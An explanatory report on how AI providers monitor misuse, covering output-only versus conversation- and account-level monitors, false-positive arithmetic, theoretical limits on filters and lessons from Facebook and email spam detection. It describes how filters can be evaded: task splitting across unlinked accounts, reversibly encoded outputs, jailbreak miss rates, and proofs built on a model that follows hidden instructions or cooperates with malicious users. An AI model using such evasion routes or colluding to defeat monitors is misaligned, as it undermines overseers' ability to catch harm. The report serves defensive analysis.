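# What AI Misuse Monitoring Misses When It Looks Only at Outputs, Reports and Flagged Text

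## How misuse monitoring works and what each signal shows

Misuse monitoring means watching how people use a deployed AI model so that the company running it can find and stop harmful use. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer models through chat applications like ChatGPT and through APIs, which let other businesses build the models into their own products. Nearly all of this use is ordinary, but a small part comes from people who want help with fraud, malware, threats, weapons or the sexual abuse of children. Usually, software scans a large amount of traffic, and people review the little it flags.

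Monitoring works alongside other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it with model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) and safeguards that block harmful use outright. Training alone does not yet prevent all misuse, as Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes, and developers of the most capable models now routinely add separate classifiers to check requests and responses. A classifier here is a model that sorts text or images into categories such as harmful and harmless, usually by giving each item a numerical score.

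In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Javadi, Norval and colleagues sorted possible warning signs in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* by whether they came from content or metadata (data about the use, such as its timing and volume), and whether they concerned one customer or many. In their example, a customer who submits a very large number of different faces to a face-recognition service over time may be running surveillance.

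*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI first aimed its detection at the misuse it expected, political disinformation and malware, but then found people using GPT-3 for spam about dubious medical products and for role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs to hinder disinformation, but a pilot study showed that such limits had little effect on violations.

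### One exchange, from prompt to decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT a series of questions about a past mass attack. The user may be a student, a novelist, a frightened neighbour, or someone planning an attack. The model may answer fully, answer without operational detail, or refuse. Automated systems also analyse the user's content and behaviour. OpenAI says it uses classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a case before judging it), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

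OpenAI does not give its scores or thresholds in that account, but the general form is well understood. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its input, how often it scores that input for suspicion, and how it calculates the score. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the exchange, conversation or account as possibly harmful. The paper's own monitors score from 1 to 10. If the threshold is 7 and the questions about the attack score 8, the conversation goes to review. If they score 4, the monitor does not flag them, and most likely no employee reads the conversation.

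A flag is only a suspicion. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can dismiss the case, send it for closer review, or decide that the user broke the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. A limited number of cases are investigated further under structured criteria, and the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a means and a time.

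Monitoring can now lead to outcomes other than a ban, referral or dismissal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists warnings and limits on sharing content. In late October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user appears to fixate on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an even earlier intervention, in which a classifier that detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware can trigger extra instructions to the company's model, Claude, during the conversation.

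Sometimes an AI model does the reviewing instead of a person. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes this process for the OpenAI models that the company sells through its cloud. By default, an AI model reviews the flagged material that Microsoft samples. Employees may step in when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain.

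The public figures on outcomes are hard to interpret. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities from July to September 2026, but it did not give the number of users or conversations behind them, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material separately, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. It sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Both figures cover only what the system caught and passed on, so they don't show what it missed.

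### What a monitor can read

The evidence in the example included what the user typed, what the model answered, how the conversation developed, and what the account had done before. A provider can also use several other kinds of evidence.

| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The response | It shows harmful text, code or images that the model actually produced. |
| The prompt | It shows what the user wanted, including requests that the model refused. |
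| The whole conversation | It can show a purpose that emerges over many turns, each of them harmless alone. |
| Account history | It can show repetition, escalation, and tasks that a user has spread over days or weeks. |
| Links between accounts | They can show one person or group behind several accounts, or a banned user who has returned. |
| Payment and network data | They can show who pays, where requests come from, and whether accounts share a card or a connection. |
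| Internal activations | A model's numerical states can carry traces of a harmful request that its wording obscures. |
| User reports | They can bring in harm that a victim or bystander noticed and the software did not. |
| Information from outside the service | It can show what people did with the output, for instance in a scam or a piece of malware. |

An output-only monitor judges a model's outputs, or text that somebody has already reported or flagged, without the prompt, the account or the model's internals. A content monitor reads only the prompts and responses of one conversation. The difference is clearest when a model refuses a request. The refusal is harmless text, so an output-only monitor has nothing to flag, even though the prompt may be the strongest evidence of intent the provider will get.

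Looking at prompts without the responses also causes problems. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who was arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. His lawyer argues that investigators received only his queries, not ChatGPT's replies.

Some harm arises only from several exchanges taken together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, an operation that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that gives each interaction a single score will score both users about the same. To tell them apart, a provider needs a stateful monitor, which carries evidence forward from earlier messages, conversations or accounts.

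What such a monitor can examine depends partly on contracts and storage. Google's *Abuse monitoring* for its Gemini API sets a 55-day retention period for prompts, context and outputs. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google may log prompts only after an automated classifier detects suspicious activity, so a conversation the classifier doesn't flag leaves no abuse log for investigators to consult later. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. For models it designates as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, though some approved customers can opt out.

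Account history is also less informative when the account belongs to a business, because thousands of people may use the company's product and all their requests may reach the model's provider under the company's name. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* encourages businesses to pass on a scrambled identifier for each end user, which lets Anthropic trace a violation more precisely. Without it, Anthropic may not be able to tell one persistent offender from fifty curious customers.

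Large providers already combine these signals. Anthropic runs classifiers on single exchanges, looks for patterns of violations by account, compares spikes in activity with normal use, and checks its own data against outside reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's investigators as a safety net for harms that standard detection did not catch. Microsoft scores how often and how severely a customer's traffic sets off its classifiers, and gives extra weight to repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An output-only monitor is therefore often just one component of a system. Neither company's description of its system gives the share of cases that each signal finds, so it is less clear how much each component contributes.

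### Three ways for misuse to get through

People tend to describe any misuse that went unstopped as something the monitor missed. That word covers three failures with different remedies.

Sometimes nothing in what the monitor read distinguished harmful use from ordinary use, as with the click farm. This report calls such a class of misuse a blind spot, as opposed to a chance error. A better classifier reading the same text will not remove a blind spot. Nor will a lower threshold, which would flag the website testers along with the fraudsters. The provider has to read something else. Blind spots depend on what a particular monitor reads, so a click farm that is undetectable in one exchange may be obvious to a monitor that reads a week of them.

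In other cases the signal was present but the monitor misclassified it. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse and published its error rates, which is unusual in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. These errors are systematic, but the evidence of abuse is in the picture, so they are not a blind spot in the sense above. Better training data might narrow the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that figures like these help an organisation decide where to set its threshold and when to bring in a human reviewer.

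The remaining failure comes after detection, when people receive a flag and do too little about it. Months before the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada, OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned an account belonging to the attacker but did not alert police, as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, acknowledged in a letter to a Canadian minister. In that case, the rule for referring accounts to police needed to change.

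These failures can overlap. A reviewer may dismiss a correct flag because the evidence that would have settled the matter sat in another account.

### Why providers set high thresholds

Three quantities limit how far a monitoring team can lower the threshold and rely on reviewers to sort out the rest. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all use, flagged or not, that is harmful.

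Take 100,000 conversations, one of them harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures sound good. On average the monitor flags 0.9 harmful conversations, and it also flags 0.1% of the 99,999 harmless ones, which is about 100. That makes about 110 false flags for each true one. In general:

false flags per true flag = (false-positive rate × share of harmless use) ÷ (recall × base rate)

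A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation in this example has less than a 1% chance of finding misuse. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same monitor would produce about 100,000 false flags daily. Even perfect recall would only reduce the number of false flags per true one from 110 to 100. Cutting the false-positive rate helps much more, and the quickest way to do that is to raise the threshold. If a higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 60%, reviewers see about 17 false flags for each true one, but the monitor misses four in ten harmful conversations instead of one in ten.

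Test results can mislead on this point because, as Pramod and colleagues note, misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it. They compare monitors by their recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. That is reasonable for ranking monitors, but in the example above, a 10% rate would mean about 11,000 false flags for every true one.

Better classifiers ease the trade-off. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new image classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive images, making each flag about twice as likely to be right. At one early partner, the media-generation company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

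False positives take up reviewers' time and can also get legitimate users banned. Anthropic's *Platform Security* reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans (about 4% of appeals). Reversals give only a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, because some wrongly banned users may have left without appealing.

The other way to improve the ratio is to change the base rate. If a provider applies the same monitor to a group of accounts in which one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, it gets about one false flag for each true one. Account history, account linking and outside tips are useful largely because they help a provider decide where to look. An independent second check can have a similar effect. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, may be suitable. In *Monitoring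 Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) say their probes use little enough compute to run on every token (the small units in which a model reads and writes text). A second classifier that reads the same text as the first is a weaker check, because it is likely to misjudge the same conversations.

Providers learn about false flags from reviewers and appeals, but they have no comparable source for the harmful conversations they miss. Sumers and colleagues point out that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern services, so a harmful conversation that scores just below the threshold usually stays unread.

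## Theoretical limits on judging misuse from text

Monitoring that looks only at text can miss some misuse because people with opposite purposes can send the same request and receive the same answer. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might ask this. Such a request is dual-use, because the answer serves harmless and harmful purposes equally well.

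### A ceiling on any classifier

Suppose many people send such a request. Let P be the distribution of the model's answers when the user has a harmful purpose, and Q the distribution when the purpose is harmless. Answers vary even among users with the same purpose, because the model generates text partly at random and users phrase the request differently.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference, over all sets of answers, between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no answer can occur under both.

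However complicated an output-only monitor is inside, it ends up dividing answers into those it flags and those it does not. Call the flagged set F. The monitor's recall is the probability that an answer from harmful use falls in F, written P(F), and its false-positive rate is Q(F). So:

recall − false-positive rate = P(F) − Q(F) ≤ total variation distance between P and Q

The inequality follows from the definition because F is one of the sets that the distance takes into account. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the general form, which also covers a detector that flags some answers only with a certain probability, so adding randomness does not avoid the limit.

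If the distance is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, recall is at most 10.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor that reached this limit would still produce about 990 false flags for each true one and miss about nine in ten harmful cases.

Actual recall can be far below the limit. Suppose harmful users get a step-by-step answer 15% of the time and harmless users 5% of the time, and the answers are otherwise alike. The distance is again 0.1. A monitor that flags every step-by-step answer has 15% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, which is as good as the bound allows. To lower the false-positive rate to 0.1%, it could flag only one in fifty of those answers, and recall would fall to 0.3%. At that rate, recall near 10.1% is possible only if nearly all the difference between the groups lies in answers that harmless users hardly ever receive.

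Researchers disagreed in 2023 about what the same bound implies for detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used it to argue that even the best detector gets worse as AI writing comes closer to human writing. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the mathematics but thought the conclusion too conservative, because a detector can often examine many texts from one source. If the two sources differ at all, the distance between collections of their texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed rises with the inverse square of the original distance, so half the distance requires about four times as many texts. For a misuse monitor, this approach depends on knowing which texts came from the same person.

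The bound does not specify how large the distance is. It is probably large for a threat addressed to a named person, since few harmless requests produce anything similar, but it may be close to zero for the question about viral proteins. A provider can estimate Q from ordinary traffic, but it has to estimate P from the harmful cases that somebody caught, which are likely to be the more conspicuous ones.

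### What prompts, accounts and activations can add

Letting a monitor read the prompt as well as the answer can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged, because the monitor can ignore the prompt and use any rule for flagging answers alone. The same is true of account history and payment data.

Suppose both groups receive identical answers to the protein question, so an output-only monitor can do no better than guess. Suppose also that 30% of the harmful users had earlier asked for something dangerous and been refused, compared with 0.1% of the harmless ones. A monitor that flags every user with such a refusal has 30% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Including the refusal history therefore raises the distance from zero to at least 0.299.

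Some additional data is easy to fake. Wybitul points out that safety systems often infer a user's situation from the chat itself, where anyone can claim to be a researcher. Once harmful users learn to make this claim, it no longer distinguishes them from other users. Wybitul proposes using verified identity, institutional affiliation or official certification instead, and estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related request would affect only 0.85% of queries. Verification still would not reveal intent, since a certified virologist can mean harm.

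A related result, the data-processing inequality, implies that a summary, translation or risk score calculated from a text cannot separate two groups of users better than the text itself could. A monitor reading the original texts could flag every text that produces a flagged summary, and it would get the same recall and false-positive rate as a monitor reading the summaries. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this reasoning to language models and states that "information can only be lost by processing data".

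A model computes its activations from the text it has read and written, including any instructions a business has placed ahead of the user's prompt, so they cannot reveal an intent that leaves no trace in that text. If the model reads and writes the same text for the vaccine researcher and the attacker, the activations are the same too, and no probe can tell the two apart. In principle, a probe can do better than an output-only monitor because activations also reflect the prompt, but it cannot do better than an ideal content monitor that reads everything the model read and wrote.

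Real content monitors are not ideal, though. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) observes that a language model's representations of a sentence contain the same information as the sentence but are much more useful in practice to other models. Understanding a convoluted prompt takes computation, which the model may already have done before a probe reads its internal state. The probe's advantage is therefore practical. It may need less computation to run, or it may pick up a meaning that a small text classifier would miss, though only tests can show how often it picks up such meanings.

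### Requests that are harmless one by one

In task splitting, a user divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues define it formally as a sequence of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim none of them could accomplish alone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI models for the cover letters and interview answers, which is help that many honest applicants also ask for.

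Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it matters whether a provider can connect such requests. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to a harmful user, and each request is twice as likely to come from a harmful user as from a harmless one. Suppose too that the requests are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which kind of user is asking, one request tells us nothing about the next. Each request then doubles the odds:

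odds of a harmful user after n requests = 2ⁿ × (1 ÷ 99,999)

| Requests linked to one user | Probability that the user is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 10 | about 1% |
| 17 | about 57% |
| 20 | about 91% |

If the same person sends the seventeen requests from seventeen accounts that the provider cannot link, the probability of misuse for each account stays at 1 in 50,000. The same text would raise the probability above one half if the provider could link the accounts.

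The calculation assumes that requests are independent, but real requests come in clusters. A virology student who asks one question about surface proteins will probably ask several more. If seventeen related requests carry only as much evidence as five independent ones, the probability reaches only about 1 in 3,100 instead of 57%. Dependence can also help the provider, because a set of requests that fit together into a working scheme may be far rarer among harmless users than the separate requests would suggest. A monitor has some chance of detecting this if it reads the requests together, but not if it only adds up a score for each one.

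The calculation also has to include requests that lower the odds of misuse. A heavy user with thousands of requests may well send seventeen slightly suspicious ones by chance, and a provider that counts only those will suspect many such customers. False links cause a similar problem because they combine evidence about unrelated people.

A provider that cannot link accounts through payment or network data can still look for accounts that behave alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studies this approach for illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs, against its provider's terms, to train a competing model. The campaign runs through many accounts, and the monitor searches for groups of them whose queries are unusual when taken together.

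Ordinary users act in groups too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may run a test from several accounts. Suppose a harmless group appears in one week out of five, and its queries follow exactly the same distribution as the campaign's. Any detector must then flag the group, when it appears, with the same probability as it flags the campaign. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of the weeks when it is active, because flagging the harmless group in 5% of the weeks when it appears produces false alarms in 1% of all weeks. In general, the detection rate cannot exceed the tolerated false-alarm rate divided by the fraction of weeks in which the harmless group appears.

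If a misuse campaign differs even slightly from ordinary use, the evidence accumulates from week to week. Khilar shows that the average time to detection is inversely proportional to the size of that difference, assuming the campaign persists and the weekly scores are independent. Under these assumptions, imitating ordinary use more closely delays detection but doesn't prevent it, as long as some difference remains.

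Khilar also tested the idea on real chat logs. When a simple campaign held more than a tenth of the monitored accounts, the monitor detected it in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. At shares of 2.5% or below, no detector was both powerful and well enough calibrated to deploy, and on a large commercial service the share would be lower still. The method did much better when it was given 30% of a campaign's accounts. It then recovered 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test used favourable thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Even partial account linking may therefore help providers find many more accounts than it directly identifies.

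### What the impossibility proofs assume

The limits above concern how much information a monitor has. Other researchers have asked what a filter can guarantee against an adversary who chooses the worst possible input. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) models a filter as a function that passes permitted text and replaces any other text with permitted text, such as a refusal.

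Glukhov and colleagues begin with computer code. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Harmful behaviour is such a property, so no filter can sort every possible program correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to prompts and answers of limited length. The theorem also doesn't show how many programs are hard to judge, so a filter might still be right about nearly all the code that people actually request.

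Their second theorem does cover answers of limited length, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer that the user specifies.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not.
- A transformed harmful text still counts as harmful if the recipient can recover the original.

Under these assumptions, any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one in disguise. So unless nothing is forbidden, a filter that must never let forbidden content through has to block everything.

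The proof applies only to monitors that look at outputs alone and aim to make no mistakes, so it doesn't rule out a useful monitor that makes some. It depends on what is possible, not on how probable it is, so it doesn't show that disguised answers are common. According to the paper, the strict impossibility would not carry over to a method that considers inputs and outputs together. The paper does not consider methods that read a model's internal representations.

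The paper's argument about task splitting applies even to a filter that judges each text perfectly, because a filter that sees one exchange at a time cannot account for what the user has obtained in the others. In practice, though, the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and somebody who knows that may not need much help. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the matter as a computer security problem and use tools such as access control and user monitoring.

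A later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), measures how much an answer gives away instead of asking whether it is permitted. It distinguishes a security adversary, who succeeds when the model produces forbidden text, from an inferential adversary, who works out something forbidden from answers that are all acceptable. An output-only monitor that looks for forbidden text is designed to catch the first kind.

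They define "impermissible information leakage" for the inferential adversary. In the simplest case, it is the adversary's confidence in the correct answer after the exchange, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that confidence to their confidence before it. Someone who goes from 10% to 90% scores about 2.0 with natural logarithms. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% also becomes nine times as confident but scores only 0.02, which seems right because they still know almost nothing.

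If a provider can guarantee that no single exchange leaks more than ε on average, then k exchanges provably leak at most k × ε, plus a term for the dependence between answers. That term disappears if, for instance, the answers are independent given what the adversary already believes. A provider that wants to hold the total to ε over seventeen exchanges must then cut the allowance for each one to ε/17. It also has to know that all seventeen come from the same user, since someone with several unlinked accounts would get a new allowance with each.

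Such a guarantee makes the model less useful to honest users. One scheme in the paper withholds answers at random. If the worst possible answer would leak twenty times the allowance, the model can respond only 5% of the time, and harmless users lose 95% of its usefulness wherever the scheme applies. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under every scheme of this kind, tight control of leakage restricts what harmless users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden ones. The proofs require a list of forbidden questions and a description of what adversaries might already believe, and providers rarely have that description. In the paper's test on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, an automated attack based on task splitting extracted more information than a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) and set off the safety filter less often.

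*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on prompt filters from computing time. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to seal a message quickly so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The main theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model it guards and has no access to the model's weights, and that harmless users send a wide variety of prompts. Under these assumptions, for any source of harmless prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which the filter cannot tell the two sources apart.

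The assumption about speed is realistic, because providers generally want their filters to be much smaller and cheaper than their main models. The model in the proof is less realistic. Ball and colleagues design it to uncover and follow hidden instructions, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived and do not prove that any existing model behaves this way. They also prove, in two further theorems, that even filters with far more computing time fail when the model actively cooperates with malicious users.

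Their theorem on output filters covers a content monitor that sees both the prompt and the answer and may use more computation than the model. They prove that for every model, there is another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and computing it may take far longer than either the model or the filter has. But they constructed this measure for the proof, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem doesn't address whether real fraud or malware resembles the constructed case.

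Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) published the paper at a conference under a new title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, with a reply to the objection that its counterexample is contrived. They argue that an outside body without access to a model's weights would need a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule one out. This is a good answer to a regulator who hopes external filters can guarantee safety. It is less relevant to a company filtering its own model, which the company can inspect. The new version adds an experiment in which two deployed filters let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Those miss rates are high, but small classifiers miss things for many reasons, and the result doesn't show that the mechanism in the theorem was responsible.

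Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. This is compatible with the data-processing argument, which ignores how much computation a monitor needs. An ideal monitor with unlimited time could work out from the text whatever the model worked out, but a fast filter may not be able to. If the model has already uncovered a hidden instruction, a probe might find traces of it in the activations with little computation, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

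### Typical misusers and worst cases

Proofs that some input defeats every filter of a certain kind don't show how often anyone will send such an input. Recall is an average over actual misusers, many of whom may make no effort to hide. Rice's theorem has always limited what antivirus software can detect, yet the software still stops a great deal of malware.

In 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He still recommends finding and fixing weaknesses until a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford.

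This response to the theorems of Glukhov and Ball seems largely right, but averages can hide the cases that matter most. The few users capable of serious harm may also be the most careful, so a monitor that removes only careless accounts would miss them. Misusers also don't all need to be skilled, since someone else can automate the difficult part. The attack that Glukhov and colleagues tested in 2024 was automated and ran on small, freely available models.

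Unlike a worst-case result, the total variation bound applies to whatever mix of users a provider has, and it doesn't assume that any of them is clever. Someone who asks the question about viral proteins once, in plain words, and receives the ordinary answer hasn't evaded anything, but an output-only monitor still has no grounds to flag it.

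## What spam, fraud and encrypted messaging taught about content and behaviour

Social networks and email services looked for abuse in behaviour long before chatbots existed, often because the content gave no sign of it. A Facebook Like, for example, has no text. It links a user to a Page, the public profile of a business or other organisation. A Like that somebody paid for is identical to a sincere one, so no classifier could separate them by examining one Like at a time.

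### How Facebook found accounts that act together

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used to find fraudulent Likes based on who gave each Like, to which Page, and when. The system exploits the fact that people who sell Likes have to use the same accounts for one customer after another, because Facebook's other defences make it hard to control many accounts.

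CopyCatch therefore searches for groups of accounts that Liked the same Pages at around the same times. Its operator sets a minimum number of accounts, a minimum number of Pages and a time window. With the paper's example settings, the system flags any 20 accounts that all Liked the same five Pages, if their Likes for each Page fell within a week. Twenty strangers might Like a band's Page in the week it releases an album, but they are unlikely to also Like the same four other Pages at around the same times by chance. Each Page has its own window, so the system can still detect a group that serves one customer in January and the next in July. A looser version also catches accounts that match on most, but not all, of the Pages.

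Nobody can check every possible group among billions of Likes, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes and improves each candidate group. It alternates between shifting the time windows to include more accounts and swapping in Pages that cover more of those accounts' Likes.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, works as follows:

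1. For every action, it records the account, the time, and either the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or the target, such as a Page or an Instagram user.
2. It compares accounts in pairs. Two actions match if they share an address or target and happen close together, for instance within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct actions, with each match counted once.
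3. It links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts joined by a chain of links form a cluster.
4. It discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts and passes on the rest for action or inspection.

Suppose one account uploads 10 photos from an address in a week, another uploads 12 from the same address, and eight of these uploads match. Their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 12 − 8), or about 0.57. Two housemates with the same upload counts but only one match would score 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05. Facebook kept its real thresholds secret.

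Cao and colleagues suggest that abusive accounts act at similar times for economic reasons. An operator has a limited number of machines for limited periods, and customers want a certain number of followers by a certain date. One group of 450 accounts in the paper posted spam photos advertising diet pills, switching among a small set of IP addresses over a week. A random sample of 450 ordinary users spread their uploads across the week and used far more addresses.

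### What the checks established

In August 2013 SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of these accounts by hand to estimate precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. Estimated precision was 99.0% for Page Likes, 99.7% for Instagram follows, and 100% for app installations, photo uploads and logins. Cao and colleagues do not give the sample sizes.

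Even at 99.0% precision, about 7,300 of the 730,000 accounts flagged for Page Likes would have been legitimate. Facebook could tolerate this because its response was mild: it challenged the accounts with CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from software) and cancelled the suspicious actions. The drawback was that between 5% and 15% of the accounts were flagged again, some after passing the challenge.

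Investigators examined 22 randomly selected clusters that CopyCatch had found and concluded that all of them involved deceit, though with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. Only five of the clusters used fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, which acted through real people's accounts. The pattern of Likes revealed the operation, but it did not show that the account holders had knowingly taken part.

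None of these figures measures recall, because the investigators examined only what the systems flagged, not what they let through. Beutel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of recall. They ran CopyCatch 20 times from different random starting points, and after the eleventh run, on average only 13% of the accounts it caught were new. This suggests that it had found most of the groups that fit its definition. It also found nearly all the large attacks they planted in artificial data, but it had trouble with attacks of the minimum size.

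Facebook's other detectors had missed between 76% and 98% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found in the three areas where their results can be compared: Page Likes, Instagram follows and logins. Many of those detectors also monitored behaviour, looking for abrupt changes in activity, so these figures are not a comparison of behaviour with content. SynchroTrap found the additional accounts largely by comparing accounts with one another.

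A detector of this kind can also limit the accounts it fails to catch. Under CopyCatch's illustrative settings, a seller who uses the simplest strategy to promote 100 Pages with 1,000 accounts could add 5,824 of the 100,000 possible Likes quickly without being caught, according to a formula that Beutel and colleagues derive. The seller would have to add any others slowly. The researchers could not calculate the limit for the best strategy, because finding it leads to a graph theory problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that was still unsolved when they wrote.

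### Spam detection without reading the message

Email providers can usually read the messages they filter, but doing so takes computing power, and spammers can change their wording. In *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, Hao, Syed and colleagues tested how well a mail server could recognise spammers without reading their messages. Their data came from one server in a commercial filtering service run by the security company McAfee. The server handled about 25 million messages a day during two weeks in October and November 2007.

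Some of SNARE's 13 signals are available as soon as a sender tries to connect, including the sender's network, the distance between sender and recipient, the time of day, and how many other mail senders have neighbouring addresses. Distance is useful because 90% of legitimate email travelled about 2,500 miles or less.

Hao and colleagues set the classifier to catch 70% of spam, roughly what existing blacklists achieved, and measured how the false-positive rate changed as they added information.

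| Information available | False-positive rate at 70% recall |
|---|---|
| First contact only | 0.44% |
| Also message length and number of recipients | 0.29% |
| Also the sender's previous 24 hours | 0.20% |

Using a day of history and a few facts about each message cut false positives by more than half, without the system reading any of the text. The test was somewhat favourable because the researchers took McAfee's scores as the truth and used only messages that McAfee had classified with certainty.

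SNARE also had a false-positive rate of 5.2% for addresses that had not appeared in its training data, 26 times the overall rate. On one day, 43% of the false positives came from ten networks. Exempting the 50 networks with the most mistakes lowered the false-positive rate to 0.14%, but it also let through the spam from those networks, which was about 11% of all spam.

SNARE's task was easier than an AI company's because about 95% of the email in the test was spam. At that base rate, a filter with 70% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate would make one false flag for every 6,650 true ones. If only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor with the same two rates would make about 286 false flags for each true one.

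### What service providers found useful

Companies cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the people in the conversation can decrypt them. Governments have often argued that this prevents companies from acting against abuse. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, tested that assumption by asking online services what they relied on to deal with abuse.

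Pfefferkorn calls a technique content-oblivious if it works without the provider being able to open users' messages and files at will. Metadata analysis and user reports both qualify. A provider that receives a report sees the offending message only because someone chose to share it.

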